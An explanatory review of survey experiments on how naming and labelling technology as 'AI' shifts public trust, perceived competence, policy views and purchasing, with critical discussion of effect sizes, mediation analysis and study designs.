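# How labels and framing change public fear of and enthusiasm for AI

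## What labels, frames and attitudes are, and how surveys measure them

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) cover what people think of the technology, how they feel about it, and how they act on it as buyers, workers and voters. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the answers depend a good deal on wording. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that results depend on how the question is framed, who is sampled and when the survey is done.

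Suppose two shops sell the same washing machine. Both advertise that it weighs the load and picks the right cycle, but only one calls it "AI-powered". If shoppers trust one shop's machine less, or will pay more for it, they are responding to that label. Researchers build experiments from pairs like this, using products, news articles and proposed laws.

### Labels and frames

A label is a word or tag that identifies something as AI, such as "AI-powered" on a box or "made by AI" above an article. A frame is a way of presenting a subject that stresses some aspects over others. A speech about AI and redundancies presents the technology as a threat to jobs, while one about AI and early cancer diagnosis presents it as a medical tool, and both speeches may be entirely true. Scholars use the word more loosely than this. Druckman (2001) pointed out in *Implications of Framing Effects* that people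 who study anything from jury decisions to foreign policy write about frames but seldom share a precise definition.

Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, separates equivalence frames, which reword the same facts, from emphasis frames, which stress different facts. The classic equivalence frame comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine an outbreak likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the certain option, with the gamble reworded to match, and only 22% chose the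 certain option.

Emphasis frames make up about nine in ten of the frames in the political experiments that Brugman and a co-author reviewed. They are closer than equivalence frames to the way politicians and companies talk, but the results are harder to interpret. People who have just read about AI and redundancies may have learned something that the comparison group has not. If they then grow warier, they may be responding sensibly to evidence, so the change does not prove that their opinions were weakly held. Equivalence frames have some of the same problem, because a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that a third do not, hints at which side the speaker is on.

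Labels don't fit neatly on either side of this divide. Swapping "algorithm" for "artificial intelligence" in an otherwise identical text comes close to an equivalence frame. But printing "AI" on a previously unlabeled washing machine might give a shopper real information, for instance that the machine is new or sends data to the manufacturer. An experimenter can hold the rest of the description constant but can't stop readers from inferring things from the word.

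When people know little about a system, its name is one of the few cues they have, and they associate the system with whatever the name brings to mind. Hardly anyone can inspect the software a bank uses to judge loans, for example. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives an everyday case of how labels work. Someone who meets a woman as "a professor" will notice different things about her, and draw different conclusions from her manner, than someone who meets her as "a mother of four".

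The term "artificial intelligence" now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots, and it draws on audiences' familiarity with science fiction. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, argues that it was a marketing term from the start. By the account in Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues needed one name for a varied set of problems when they sought funding for a 1956 summer project. A single current chatbot can translate a letter and write a computer program, which fits poorly with Bender's further claim that all of these technologies are separate, purpose-built systems. But she argues convincingly that buyers can learn very little from the label about what a given product does. They can fill that gap with whatever they already associate with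 AI, whether that is a helpful assistant or a film about killer robots.

### Survey experiments and effect sizes

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of a word, which an ordinary poll cannot. A poll might find that owners of "AI-powered" appliances are keener on technology than other people, but it could not show whether the label made them keener or whether they chose the label because they were already keen. In a survey experiment, researchers write two versions of a text, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent to one. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the two groups will on average be alike in age, income, earlier opinions of AI and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text.

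The gap that chance alone can produce between two groups depends on how many people are in them. With 500 respondents in each group and a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, that gap will be within about six percentage points 95% of the time. A four-point gap in such a study is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

Randomisation shows what caused a difference in survey answers, but not whether people will act on those answers. A respondent who ticks "likely to buy" spends no money, has no rival machine to look at, and usually answers within minutes of reading the description. The parts of an attitude can also disagree. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what someone thinks about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The great majority of questions in AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 survey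 questions on AI, concern what people think. The same gap between attitudes and actions exists in politics. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, which looks back on his own theory of public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller (2012) points to evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions and repeat them to pollsters, but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate.

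Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate the washing machine from 1 to 7, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Those who saw the AI label give it 4.2 on average, and the others give it 4.5. The difference is −0.3, and dividing by 1.5 gives d = −0.2. The minus sign means the labelled machine got lower ratings.

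An effect of −0.2 standard deviations is small by convention. Suppose we pick one person at random from each group, and answers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The difference between the two people's answers then also follows a bell curve, centred on −0.2 standard deviations and √2 (about 1.41) times as wide, because both answers vary. The person from the group with the lower average gives the higher score when this difference is above zero. The chance of that equals the share of a standard bell curve below −0.2/1.41 = −0.14, which is about 44%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Guessing from a single rating whether someone had seen the label would therefore be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

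The same effect can still matter in aggregate. If exactly half of the unlabelled group would rate the machine above some threshold for buying it, a shift of d = −0.2 lowers the share to 42% in the labelled group. A drop of eight percentage points is large for a manufacturer, and in a referendum it would turn a tie into a clear defeat. The size of d does not depend on sample size, so a huge study can find strong evidence of an effect that is too small to matter. Because d is measured relative to how much people differ to begin with, the same 0.3-point drop in ratings yields a larger d among like-minded students than in a varied national sample.

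### Following opinion over time

Experiments compare wordings at one moment. To find out whether opinion changes over time, researchers have to ask the same question again, either of a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or of the same people (a panel study).

An American survey from 1980 shows how a panel can reveal changes that separate polls would miss. Interviewers asked the same people in January and June whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or whether trying too hard was a mistake. In the figures that Zaller and Feldman reprint, about 41% favoured cooperation in January and about 43% in June. Two separate polls would have shown almost no change. But only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 13% moved all the way from one side to the other. The totals barely changed because movements in opposite directions nearly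 cancelled out.

A repeated cross-section thus measures a country's net mood well but reveals little about how steady any one person's opinion is. A panel can track individuals, but some of them drop out between rounds, and those who stay may start to pay attention to a subject because interviewers keep raising it. It takes at least three interviews to separate a real change of mind from a careless answer. Good long-running series of either type are scarce for AI, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

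### Answers without settled opinions

The oldest explanation still in use for so much switching within six months is Philip Converse's. His 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by guessing. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report and chose an option out of politeness or habit, almost as if tossing a coin, while a smaller group held firm views. Political scientists call an answer from someone with no settled view on the question a non-attitude.

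Converse checked whether bad wording explained the unstable answers by looking at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the wording was good enough for people who cared about the issue. Answers were steadiest on school desegregation and jobs, less steady on foreign aid, and least steady on whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. Converse thought people hold steadier opinions about groups they can picture and things that affect their lives than about abstract questions. The 1950s surveys didn't ask about AI, but by his reasoning, views on whether it will take people's jobs should be steadier than views on how to license its developers.

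Zaller and Feldman accepted Converse's findings but disagreed with his psychological explanation. They argued that most people have too many opinions on an issue to give one consistent answer. They call any reason for favouring one side a "consideration", and their theory has three axioms. The first is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. The second is that which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, though people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. The third is that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that have come to mind, which for someone in a hurry may be only one. One teacher in their study firmly backed higher government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

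In the 1987 study behind this, interviewers asked several hundred Americans what went through their minds as they answered questions on jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans. Roughly three-quarters of respondents who had to stop and think before answering showed some sign of conflict, compared with 36% to 48% of those who explained themselves only afterwards. The thoughts people reported matched the side they took fairly closely, though Zaller and Feldman concede that this does not prove the thoughts produced the answers.

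Their theory explains why small changes to a questionnaire push answers in a predictable direction, which purely random answering cannot explain. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of respondents in one half of the sample would let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of that group would then let the communist reporters in. The earlier question had presumably made people think about fairness. A label or a frame would work the same way, by changing which considerations a person happens to sample, without necessarily changing their mind.

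Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found evidence against the rival view that most citizens have stable opinions which vague survey questions blur. They averaged several questions into one score, which should cancel out most of the blur. In an American panel that ran from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between scores in the two interviews was 0.88 for people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four economic issues, but only 0.36 for people who could place the candidates on none of them. If vague questions were the only problem, averaging should have made both groups' scores stable. The researchers estimate that on many issues only about 20% to 40% of citizens have stable views.

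People can hold a view on an issue without caring much about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Converse found that each controversy had its own "issue public", the minority with real opinions on it, and that the smallest of these was less than a fifth of the electorate. He argued that only these people write to newspapers or switch votes over the issue, so a large majority in a poll can have very little effect on an election. Salience can also stay hidden until something triggers it. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who in 1963 believed that voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, but Kennedy acted as though it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

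## Experiments that change only the name of the technology

Software that makes decisions about people goes by many names. The European Commission used "artificial intelligence" in its ethics guidelines, while the EU's main data protection law uses "automated means". Researchers who study public reactions to such software have used "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and other terms, often telling participants almost nothing else about the system. In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested how much the name alone changes people's answers.

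### Ten names and no description

The first study recruited 417 adults online, about four in five from the United Kingdom, and kept the 397 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw one of ten names at random, which gave about 40 raters per name. The names were artificial intelligence, algorithm, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model and technical system.

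Participants rated statements about the system without reading any description of what it did. They scored each statement, such as "has intentions" or "is controllable by humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered six qualities: competence, humanlikeness, complexity, familiarity, how far humans can control the system, and how easily people can picture it.

Participants gave "artificial intelligence" an average competence rating of 4.0. After an adjustment for how much each person enjoyed technology, "algorithm" scored 0.23 points lower and "sophisticated statistical model" 0.56 points lower. Based on the raw averages, the difference from "artificial intelligence" had a Cohen's d of about 0.5 for "algorithm" and about 1.3 for "sophisticated statistical model". With a d of 1.3, a randomly chosen person who rated "artificial intelligence" would give a higher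 score than one who rated "sophisticated statistical model" about 82% of the time. "Computer" averaged 4.2 and "computer program" 4.1, both slightly above "artificial intelligence", although chance could explain those small leads.

Participants also saw AI as more humanlike than every alternative except "decision support system", one of the nine tested. AI still averaged only 2.4 ("robot" scored 1.9), below the midpoint of 3, so on the whole participants disagreed that AI has intentions, beliefs or emotions.

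Another measure of a name's influence is the share of the variation in people's answers that it accounts for. This would be 100% if everyone who saw the same name gave the same rating and different names got different ratings. With ten names and 397 people, chance alone would produce about 2%. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in how easily people could picture the technology, 18% in competence, 14% each in humanlikeness and controllability, and 11% in complexity.

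The figure for familiarity is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone has used a computer, whereas "decision support system" is jargon. People who find the word "computer" more familiar understand the terms correctly and haven't been misled by a label. Much of this first study measures what the words mean to people. Participants had no system to judge, so the study can't show whether they would judge the same system differently under another name.

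The same participants then compared the technology they had been rating with a human on thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "AI", and the largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings varied more by task, and were 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces.

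Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people treat every name as "not a human". That may be partly right, but two of the six competence statements also mentioned humans, and names still clearly affected the competence scores. It seems at least as likely that people with a concrete task in mind rely on what they know about the task and pay less attention to the name.

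### The same decision under different names

In the second study, 622 participants judged a specific decision. Langer and colleagues took two short stories from a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a factory's system uses data about past breakdowns to assign an employee, Chris, to check a machine part. In the other, a customer service centre's system evaluates Chris by analysing the content and tone of his calls.

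Each participant read one story in which the decision-maker was either "a manager" or the technology under one of six names. They rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well. There were fourteen groups of 40 to 48 people. The table shows their average trust ratings next to the competence scores from the first study.

| Name | Competence (1–5) | Trust to evaluate Chris (1–7) | Trust to assign Chris's work (1–7) |
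|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 |

In the story where the system evaluated Chris's calls, people trusted it least when it was called "artificial intelligence" and most when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". The difference was 1.2 points, or about one standard deviation. Fairness ratings in that story ranged from 3.0 for "AI" to 4.1 for "sophisticated statistical model", compared with 5.8 for the manager. Yet of these six names, "sophisticated statistical model" had scored lowest on competence, and in the factory story people trusted it least.

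Across the six names, trust rises almost steadily with perceived competence in the factory story and tends to fall with it in the call-centre story. This could be chance, because there are only six names and the competence scores come from a separate study. But the pattern may also arise because people want a powerful machine to schedule maintenance and dislike the idea of one judging a colleague's tone of voice.

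Some of these differences have stronger evidence behind them than others. In the call-centre story, the trust gap between "AI" and "sophisticated statistical model" is about four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The gaps between "AI" and "algorithm" and between "AI" and "robot" are only about twice theirs, which just passes the usual test for statistical significance, and the team made many such comparisons. Trust also depended more on the task than on the name. Trust in "AI" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning factory work than for evaluating calls, roughly double the largest effect of a name.

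Names made more difference in the call-centre story. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people look harder for clues about a machine, such as its name, when they don't expect a machine to do the task, and that they expect software to assign maintenance work but not to evaluate an employee. The researchers add that facts about the system, such as that it was right in 95% of trials, might shrink the effect of its name, but they did not test this.

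The participants also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal and whether the procedure was free of bias. Names had no significant effect on the combined score. The researchers suggest that the effects averaged out over the seven questions. But averaging normally cancels random noise and makes a real difference easier to see, so the effects would average out only if a name raised some scores and lowered others. None of the stories mentioned appeals, either.

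Lee found that people considered an "algorithm" less fair and less trustworthy than a human manager when it evaluated work, but about equal when it assigned work. Langer and colleagues reproduced the evaluation result with all six names for the technology. For assigning work, they also reproduced Lee's result on fairness, but trust depended on the name. People trusted a "computer program" and a "robot" about as much as the manager, and trusted the technology significantly less under the other four names. The researchers conclude that the choice of term could have determined whether they confirmed or contradicted Lee's findings.

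That conclusion is a little too strong. Lee used the word "algorithm", which was among the four terms for which Lee's result on trust was not reproduced, so a change of terminology can't explain that disagreement. Also, if one name scores significantly below the manager and another doesn't, the two names don't necessarily differ from each other. In the factory story, "AI" scored 0.44 points below the manager and "robot" 0.24 below, and that 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

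Langer and colleagues also wonder whether names help explain conflicting studies of selection decisions. Lee's participants preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while participants in another team's study preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions. If the names caused that difference, people must have favoured "AI" over "algorithm", but in the call-centre story they did the opposite. No name appears to be reliably more attractive across tasks.

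### Feelings about names, and following advice

In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon (2020) used a preliminary study of 705 people to collect words related to AI, then tested how those words affected 552 participants' anxiety about the technology. People viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies". The one-page conference abstract gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

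Familiarity may be part of the reason. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, measured feelings about 25 common technology terms. Respondents rated more familiar technologies as better, those they considered advanced as less good, and physical ones as more powerful. That fits the warmth towards "computers", the most familiar of the ten names in Langer and colleagues' first study, but not the call-centre story, where people trusted "sophisticated statistical model" most even though it was the least familiar name.

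All of these are ratings rather than actions. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, went a step further and measured whether people took advice. In the first of two studies, 115 participants said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from systems under various names. One task was predicting stock prices and the other was measuring romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task, and recorded both their preferences and their Weight of Advice, a standard measure of how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

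Weight of Advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone expects a share price of $100, receives a forecast of $120 and revises their estimate to $105. They moved $5 of the $20 toward the forecast, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

Participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice, whether the task was objective or subjective. This is better evidence than a trust rating that a name can change what people do. But the two words also differ in meaning. A chatbot is a program for conversation, so someone might reasonably doubt that it is the right tool for predicting share prices. It is less obvious why that doubt would lead people to prefer an algorithm when the task concerned romantic attraction.

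### Names and views on policy

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how different names for the technology affected answers to a question closer to policy than employees' trust in a scheduling system. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published the results in 2019.

GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports an experiment based on a 2017 EU poll's statement that robots and artificial intelligence "are technologies that require careful management". Each respondent read a randomly chosen version whose subject was "AI", "AI and robots" or just "robots".

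Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. Average agreement was 0.09 points lower for "robots" than for "AI", on a scale where one point separates "tend to agree" from "totally agree". The test of all three wordings, in GovAI's *Appendix C*, gave a p-value of 0.146, which means that if wording made no difference, about one survey in seven would still show gaps at least this large. Researchers usually want that figure below one in twenty before they call a difference real.

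With some 670 people per wording, Zhang and Dafoe would probably have detected a gap of 0.15 points, so a large effect is unlikely. But almost anyone can agree with the statement, whether they want a new regulator or only competent engineers. When 82% agree and 12% don't know, there are few opponents left who might change their minds because of a different name. There may be even fewer now. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of AI polls, records partial results from GovAI's repeat of the question, published in early 2023, in which 91% agreed about AI, up from 83% in 2018.

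In a second test in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it. They left the terms undefined to learn what people already associated with them. The term changed how often people selected nine of the ten applications. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.005, and all nine were well below that. People selected the tenth application, social robots, about equally often under every term.

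Among those who saw "AI", 63% ticked virtual assistants and 56% driverless cars, but fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or film and book recommendations. All of these used AI or machine learning. On average, people who saw "automation" ticked about one more application than those who saw "AI".

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that some respondents were not paying attention, and that many did not know how common the technology was. They also point to the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop thinking of something as AI once it becomes common. If they are right about this, a question about "AI" makes people think more of novel machines than of the software they use every day.

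### Why a name changes impressions more than policy views

Asking whether "AI" is competent is close to asking what the word means. When people judge whether a technology needs careful management, their answers also depend on much else, such as how far they trust governments and companies, or whether they favour caution in general. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the name affects only some of the considerations that people average into an answer.

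A name may change support for a law much less than it changes how competent the technology seems. Suppose a name raises perceived competence by 0.5 standard deviations, about the gap between "algorithm" and "AI". Suppose also, for illustration, that each standard deviation of perceived competence raises support for some law by 0.2 standard deviations. The name would then raise support by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. That is 64 people for the change in perceived competence and 1,600 for the change in support. The 0.09-point gap in Zhang and Dafoe's survey is about 0.1 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

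A name's effects may also cancel out. Someone who thinks "AI" is more capable than an "algorithm" has more reason both to want its benefits and to fear its misuse. Those reasons could push support for regulation in opposite directions and leave average support unchanged.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence about policy is limited because Zhang and Dafoe tested only one vague statement. None of these experiments changed the name of the technology in a concrete proposal, such as a bill to make companies test their systems before release. Names could also affect how much attention a policy gets. Langer and colleagues speculate that the European Commission's guidelines would have reached fewer people if their title had included the phrase "Trustworthy Computer Programs".

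### Results from before and after ChatGPT

Most of this evidence predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed people in 2018, Ragot and colleagues and Shank and colleagues published in 2020, and Langer and colleagues had written up both of their studies by 2021. At that time, "artificial intelligence" scored just under 3 out of 5 on familiarity, well below "computer program". Many people have since used a chatbot themselves, so the scores for "AI" are probably out of date. There is less reason to think people have stopped associating different names with different things.

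Two other recent teams varied whether a text described AI in human terms, rather than changing the technology's name. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of fictional products and asked which product in each pair they trusted more. One description in each pair, chosen at random, used humanlike language, such as saying that the product "knows" or "decides" something. Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product described this way, though the researchers found signs that the effect varied with the type of product and the kind of humanlike language.

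*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer texts on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles on either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the technology in humanlike terms, and read that nobody fully understands how the models "think". The other half read instead that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

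Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about blame for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Humanlike language made little or no difference to their answers. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". They can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas a high p-value only fails to rule that possibility out.

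A further 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially. New claims about danger could therefore change people's answers within a single session, even though the choice between "think" and "mechanisms" hardly affected them. Hou and colleagues caution that a small effect of wording could still build up over years of exposure.

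## Experiments that label a product or a news article as AI

Companies and regulators usually have to decide whether to mention AI at all, rather than whether to call it "AI" or an "algorithm." A manufacturer can sell a television with or without the phrase "AI-powered" on it, and a news site can choose whether to disclose that a chatbot wrote an article. Most experiments on this decision measure what people say they would buy or believe, but a few recent studies record clicks, pledges of money and car purchases.

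### "Artificial intelligence" in a product description

The best-known evidence comes from six experiments by Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, people read about a smart television, and those whose description included the words "artificial intelligence" said they were less likely to buy it. Cicek reports that the words made people less willing to buy in all eight categories of products and services the team tested. The drop was larger for purchases that make people anxious, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics, where a failure could cost a lot of money or injure someone.

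The researchers attribute the drop to lower emotional trust. Emotional trust means feeling secure and comfortable relying on something, which is different from judging it competent. This difference could explain why the term "artificial intelligence" puts buyers off even though it scored near the top for competence in Langer and colleagues' ratings.

Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), an announcement from Washington State University, where Cicek and Gursoy work, describes two texts about the television that differed only in whether they included the term. But Gursoy told Rogelberg (2024), in *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*, that the team compared "AI" with "high tech". Tulfo's report for CNN, *Brands should avoid this popular term. It’s turning off customers*, also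 gives "high tech" as the alternative. The accounts are consistent if the researchers replaced "AI" with "high tech", since that also removes the term. This is probably what happened in most of the experiments, because Gursoy ran them and was specific about the wording.

The two designs measure different things. Suppose people rate their interest in a television at 4.0 when the description contains no boast, 4.1 when it says "AI-powered" and 4.4 when it says "high tech". "AI" would then lower interest by 0.3 points compared with "high tech" but raise it by 0.1 compared with the plain description. If the comparison text in the experiments did say "high tech", they show that "AI" is a worse selling point than "high tech", and a company that adds "AI" to a plain description might lose nothing.

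Rogelberg also mentions about 200 participants. If that is the number per experiment, it fits the total of more than 1,000 and would mean about 100 people per group. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, but only a 29% chance of detecting one of d = 0.2. If all six experiments detected a drop, the real effect was probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.2. The university's announcement doesn't include the averages needed to check this.

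### Why mediation does not prove the cause

The claim about emotional trust is based on mediation analysis, which here estimates how much of the label's effect on purchase intention occurs through trust. Researchers first estimate how much the label changes trust (a), then how much purchase intention rises with each extra point of trust among people who read the same description (b). The indirect effect is a × b, and the direct effect is the rest of the label's total effect.

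Suppose the label lowers emotional trust by 0.5 points, and each additional point of trust is associated with a 0.6-point increase in purchase intention. The label's indirect effect through trust is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 points. If the label lowers purchase intention by 0.4 points in total, trust appears to account for three-quarters of the drop.

Random assignment supports only the first step, from the label to trust. The researchers controlled who saw the label, but not how much each person trusted the television. Someone who already wants a new television may rate it as both more trustworthy and more tempting, which would make b, the estimated effect of trust on purchase intention, too large. Someone who has decided against buying may report distrust to justify the decision. The label might also make people worry about their data, and that worry could lower trust and purchase intention separately.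 In all these cases the analysis would find a sizeable indirect effect even if raising trust did not increase sales. A better test would change trust directly and measure whether purchase intention changed too, though it is hard to change trust alone.

### Experiments with mixed results

Pierre, Wang and Zambrano Rodriguez, in *Exploring the influence of ‘artificial intelligence’ mentions in advertising*, found that mentioning AI had opposite effects on people's intention to buy in two experiments. In the first, 303 people saw an advertisement for a made-up brand. Those whose version mentioned AI found it more manipulative and were less inclined to buy. In the second, with 306 people, mentioning AI raised purchase intention.

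The researchers suggest that well-known brands may benefit from mentioning AI, since a familiar name could reassure buyers. But they did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, so another difference between the experiments could explain the reversal. An experiment that varied both the brand and the label would test this explanation better. Still, the second result contradicts the idea that mentioning AI always puts buyers off.

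The consultancy Irrational Labs tested marketing text on 767 people. The label "AI-powered" did not necessarily build trust or justify a higher price, according to the business newsletter Growth Unhinged. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had a degree, a higher share than among Americans in general. The consultancy also has an interest in selling advice on such wording.

The label can also raise expectations. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people used a computer mouse. They expected to perform better when the researchers called the mouse AI-supported, but the label did not improve their performance or change how usable they found the mouse. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect on performance.

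*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a *British Food Journal* study in which people were less willing to buy food when a label said that AI had generated the picture. The label had a larger effect when the food cost more, similar to the stronger effect that Cicek and colleagues found for risky purchases. Participants linked the label with less authentic images, less effort and worse taste. Diners might reasonably want a photograph of the dish they will get, so their reaction need not reflect a general dislike of AI.

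Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) tested a similar explanation for product reviews. In three preregistered experiments, readers rated a review as lower in quality when they were told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. The effect largely disappeared when the description said that the review was based on a verified customer's experience. Readers seem to have objected mainly to the possibility that no customer had tried the product.

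Hiding the use of AI also carries a risk. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 400 people learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it actually did. Purchase intention averaged 3.06 for a company that truthfully said it used no AI, but 1.95 for one that falsely said so (d = 0.78). This difference combines dislike of AI with dislike of being lied to, and it arises only if customers find out.

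### Labels that certify an AI system

Unlike the word "AI", a certificate indicates that somebody has checked a product's quality. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label in a preregistered experiment with 100 German-speaking adults. Participants first read that green, yellow and red stood for high, intermediate and low compliance with the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. They then rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which had a label. Pfeuffer matched pictures, brand logos and labels at random so that a product's appearance would not be linked to its label.

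Trust and the intention to use a product were both lowest with a red light, higher with a yellow one and highest with a green one. Products without a label got about the same ratings as yellow ones, with average trust of about 2.5 out of 5, so a red light lowered trust and a green one raised it. Brand ratings did not show this pattern. Pfeuffer's data were about 25 times as likely if the lights had no effect on brand ratings as if they had one. Advertising slogans did not affect trust.

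People also said they would pay more for a product with a better light. This is weaker evidence, because they saw two lights and were asked how much more they would pay for the better one. The question implies an answer above zero, and nobody spent any money.

The ratings of products without a label are more informative than those of products with a red light, because participants had read that red meant untrustworthy. Participants placed middling trust in the unlabelled products. This is a reasonable guess for someone who knows that products range from bad to good but knows nothing about this one. Pfeuffer, however, considers it an unfounded bias and argues for compulsory labels. Labels would still help by replacing the guess with information, provided that the certifier's judgement is sound.

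*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum et al., 2026) found in three experiments that a certification label raised both people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and personal messages. Their average age was 28 and about two-thirds lived in Germany, so this experiment provides little evidence about older people or other countries.

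In their mediation analysis, the main mediator was cognitive trust, the judgement that a system is competent and reliable, while Cicek and colleagues found it was emotional trust. Both could be right, because a certificate offers evidence of quality and the word "AI" does not. Both findings depend on the second step of the mediation, from trust to the outcome, in which trust was not randomised.

People who had seen a certified system also placed less trust in uncertified ones. Pfeuffer's experiment could not have detected this effect, because everyone in it saw some products with labels. If the effect holds in shops, a voluntary scheme could hurt companies that have not applied for a certificate, even if their products are just as safe.

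### Clicks, pledges and car sales

None of these participants bought anything. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began to require creators to state publicly whether and how they had used AI in their projects. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (AI projects after − AI projects before) − (other projects after − other projects before)

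The subtraction removes anything that affected all projects equally, such as a weaker economy. By this estimate, the rule reduced the money pledged to AI-related projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. In the year before the rule, funding for the two groups moved in parallel, which makes the comparison more credible.

The label may not have caused the whole drop. Wang and Liang counted about 5,300 projects as AI-related because their titles or descriptions contained at least one of some 130 keywords. If AI-related projects were equally common in both years, about 3,100 of them ended after the rule began, but only 1,185 of those disclosed any use of AI. If the rule hurt only the projects that disclosed, they would have had to lose about 73% of their funding to bring the group's average down by 39.8%, which seems unlikely. Backers may also have grown suspicious of AI projects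 that disclosed nothing, or AI projects may have become less novel or less well made during that year.

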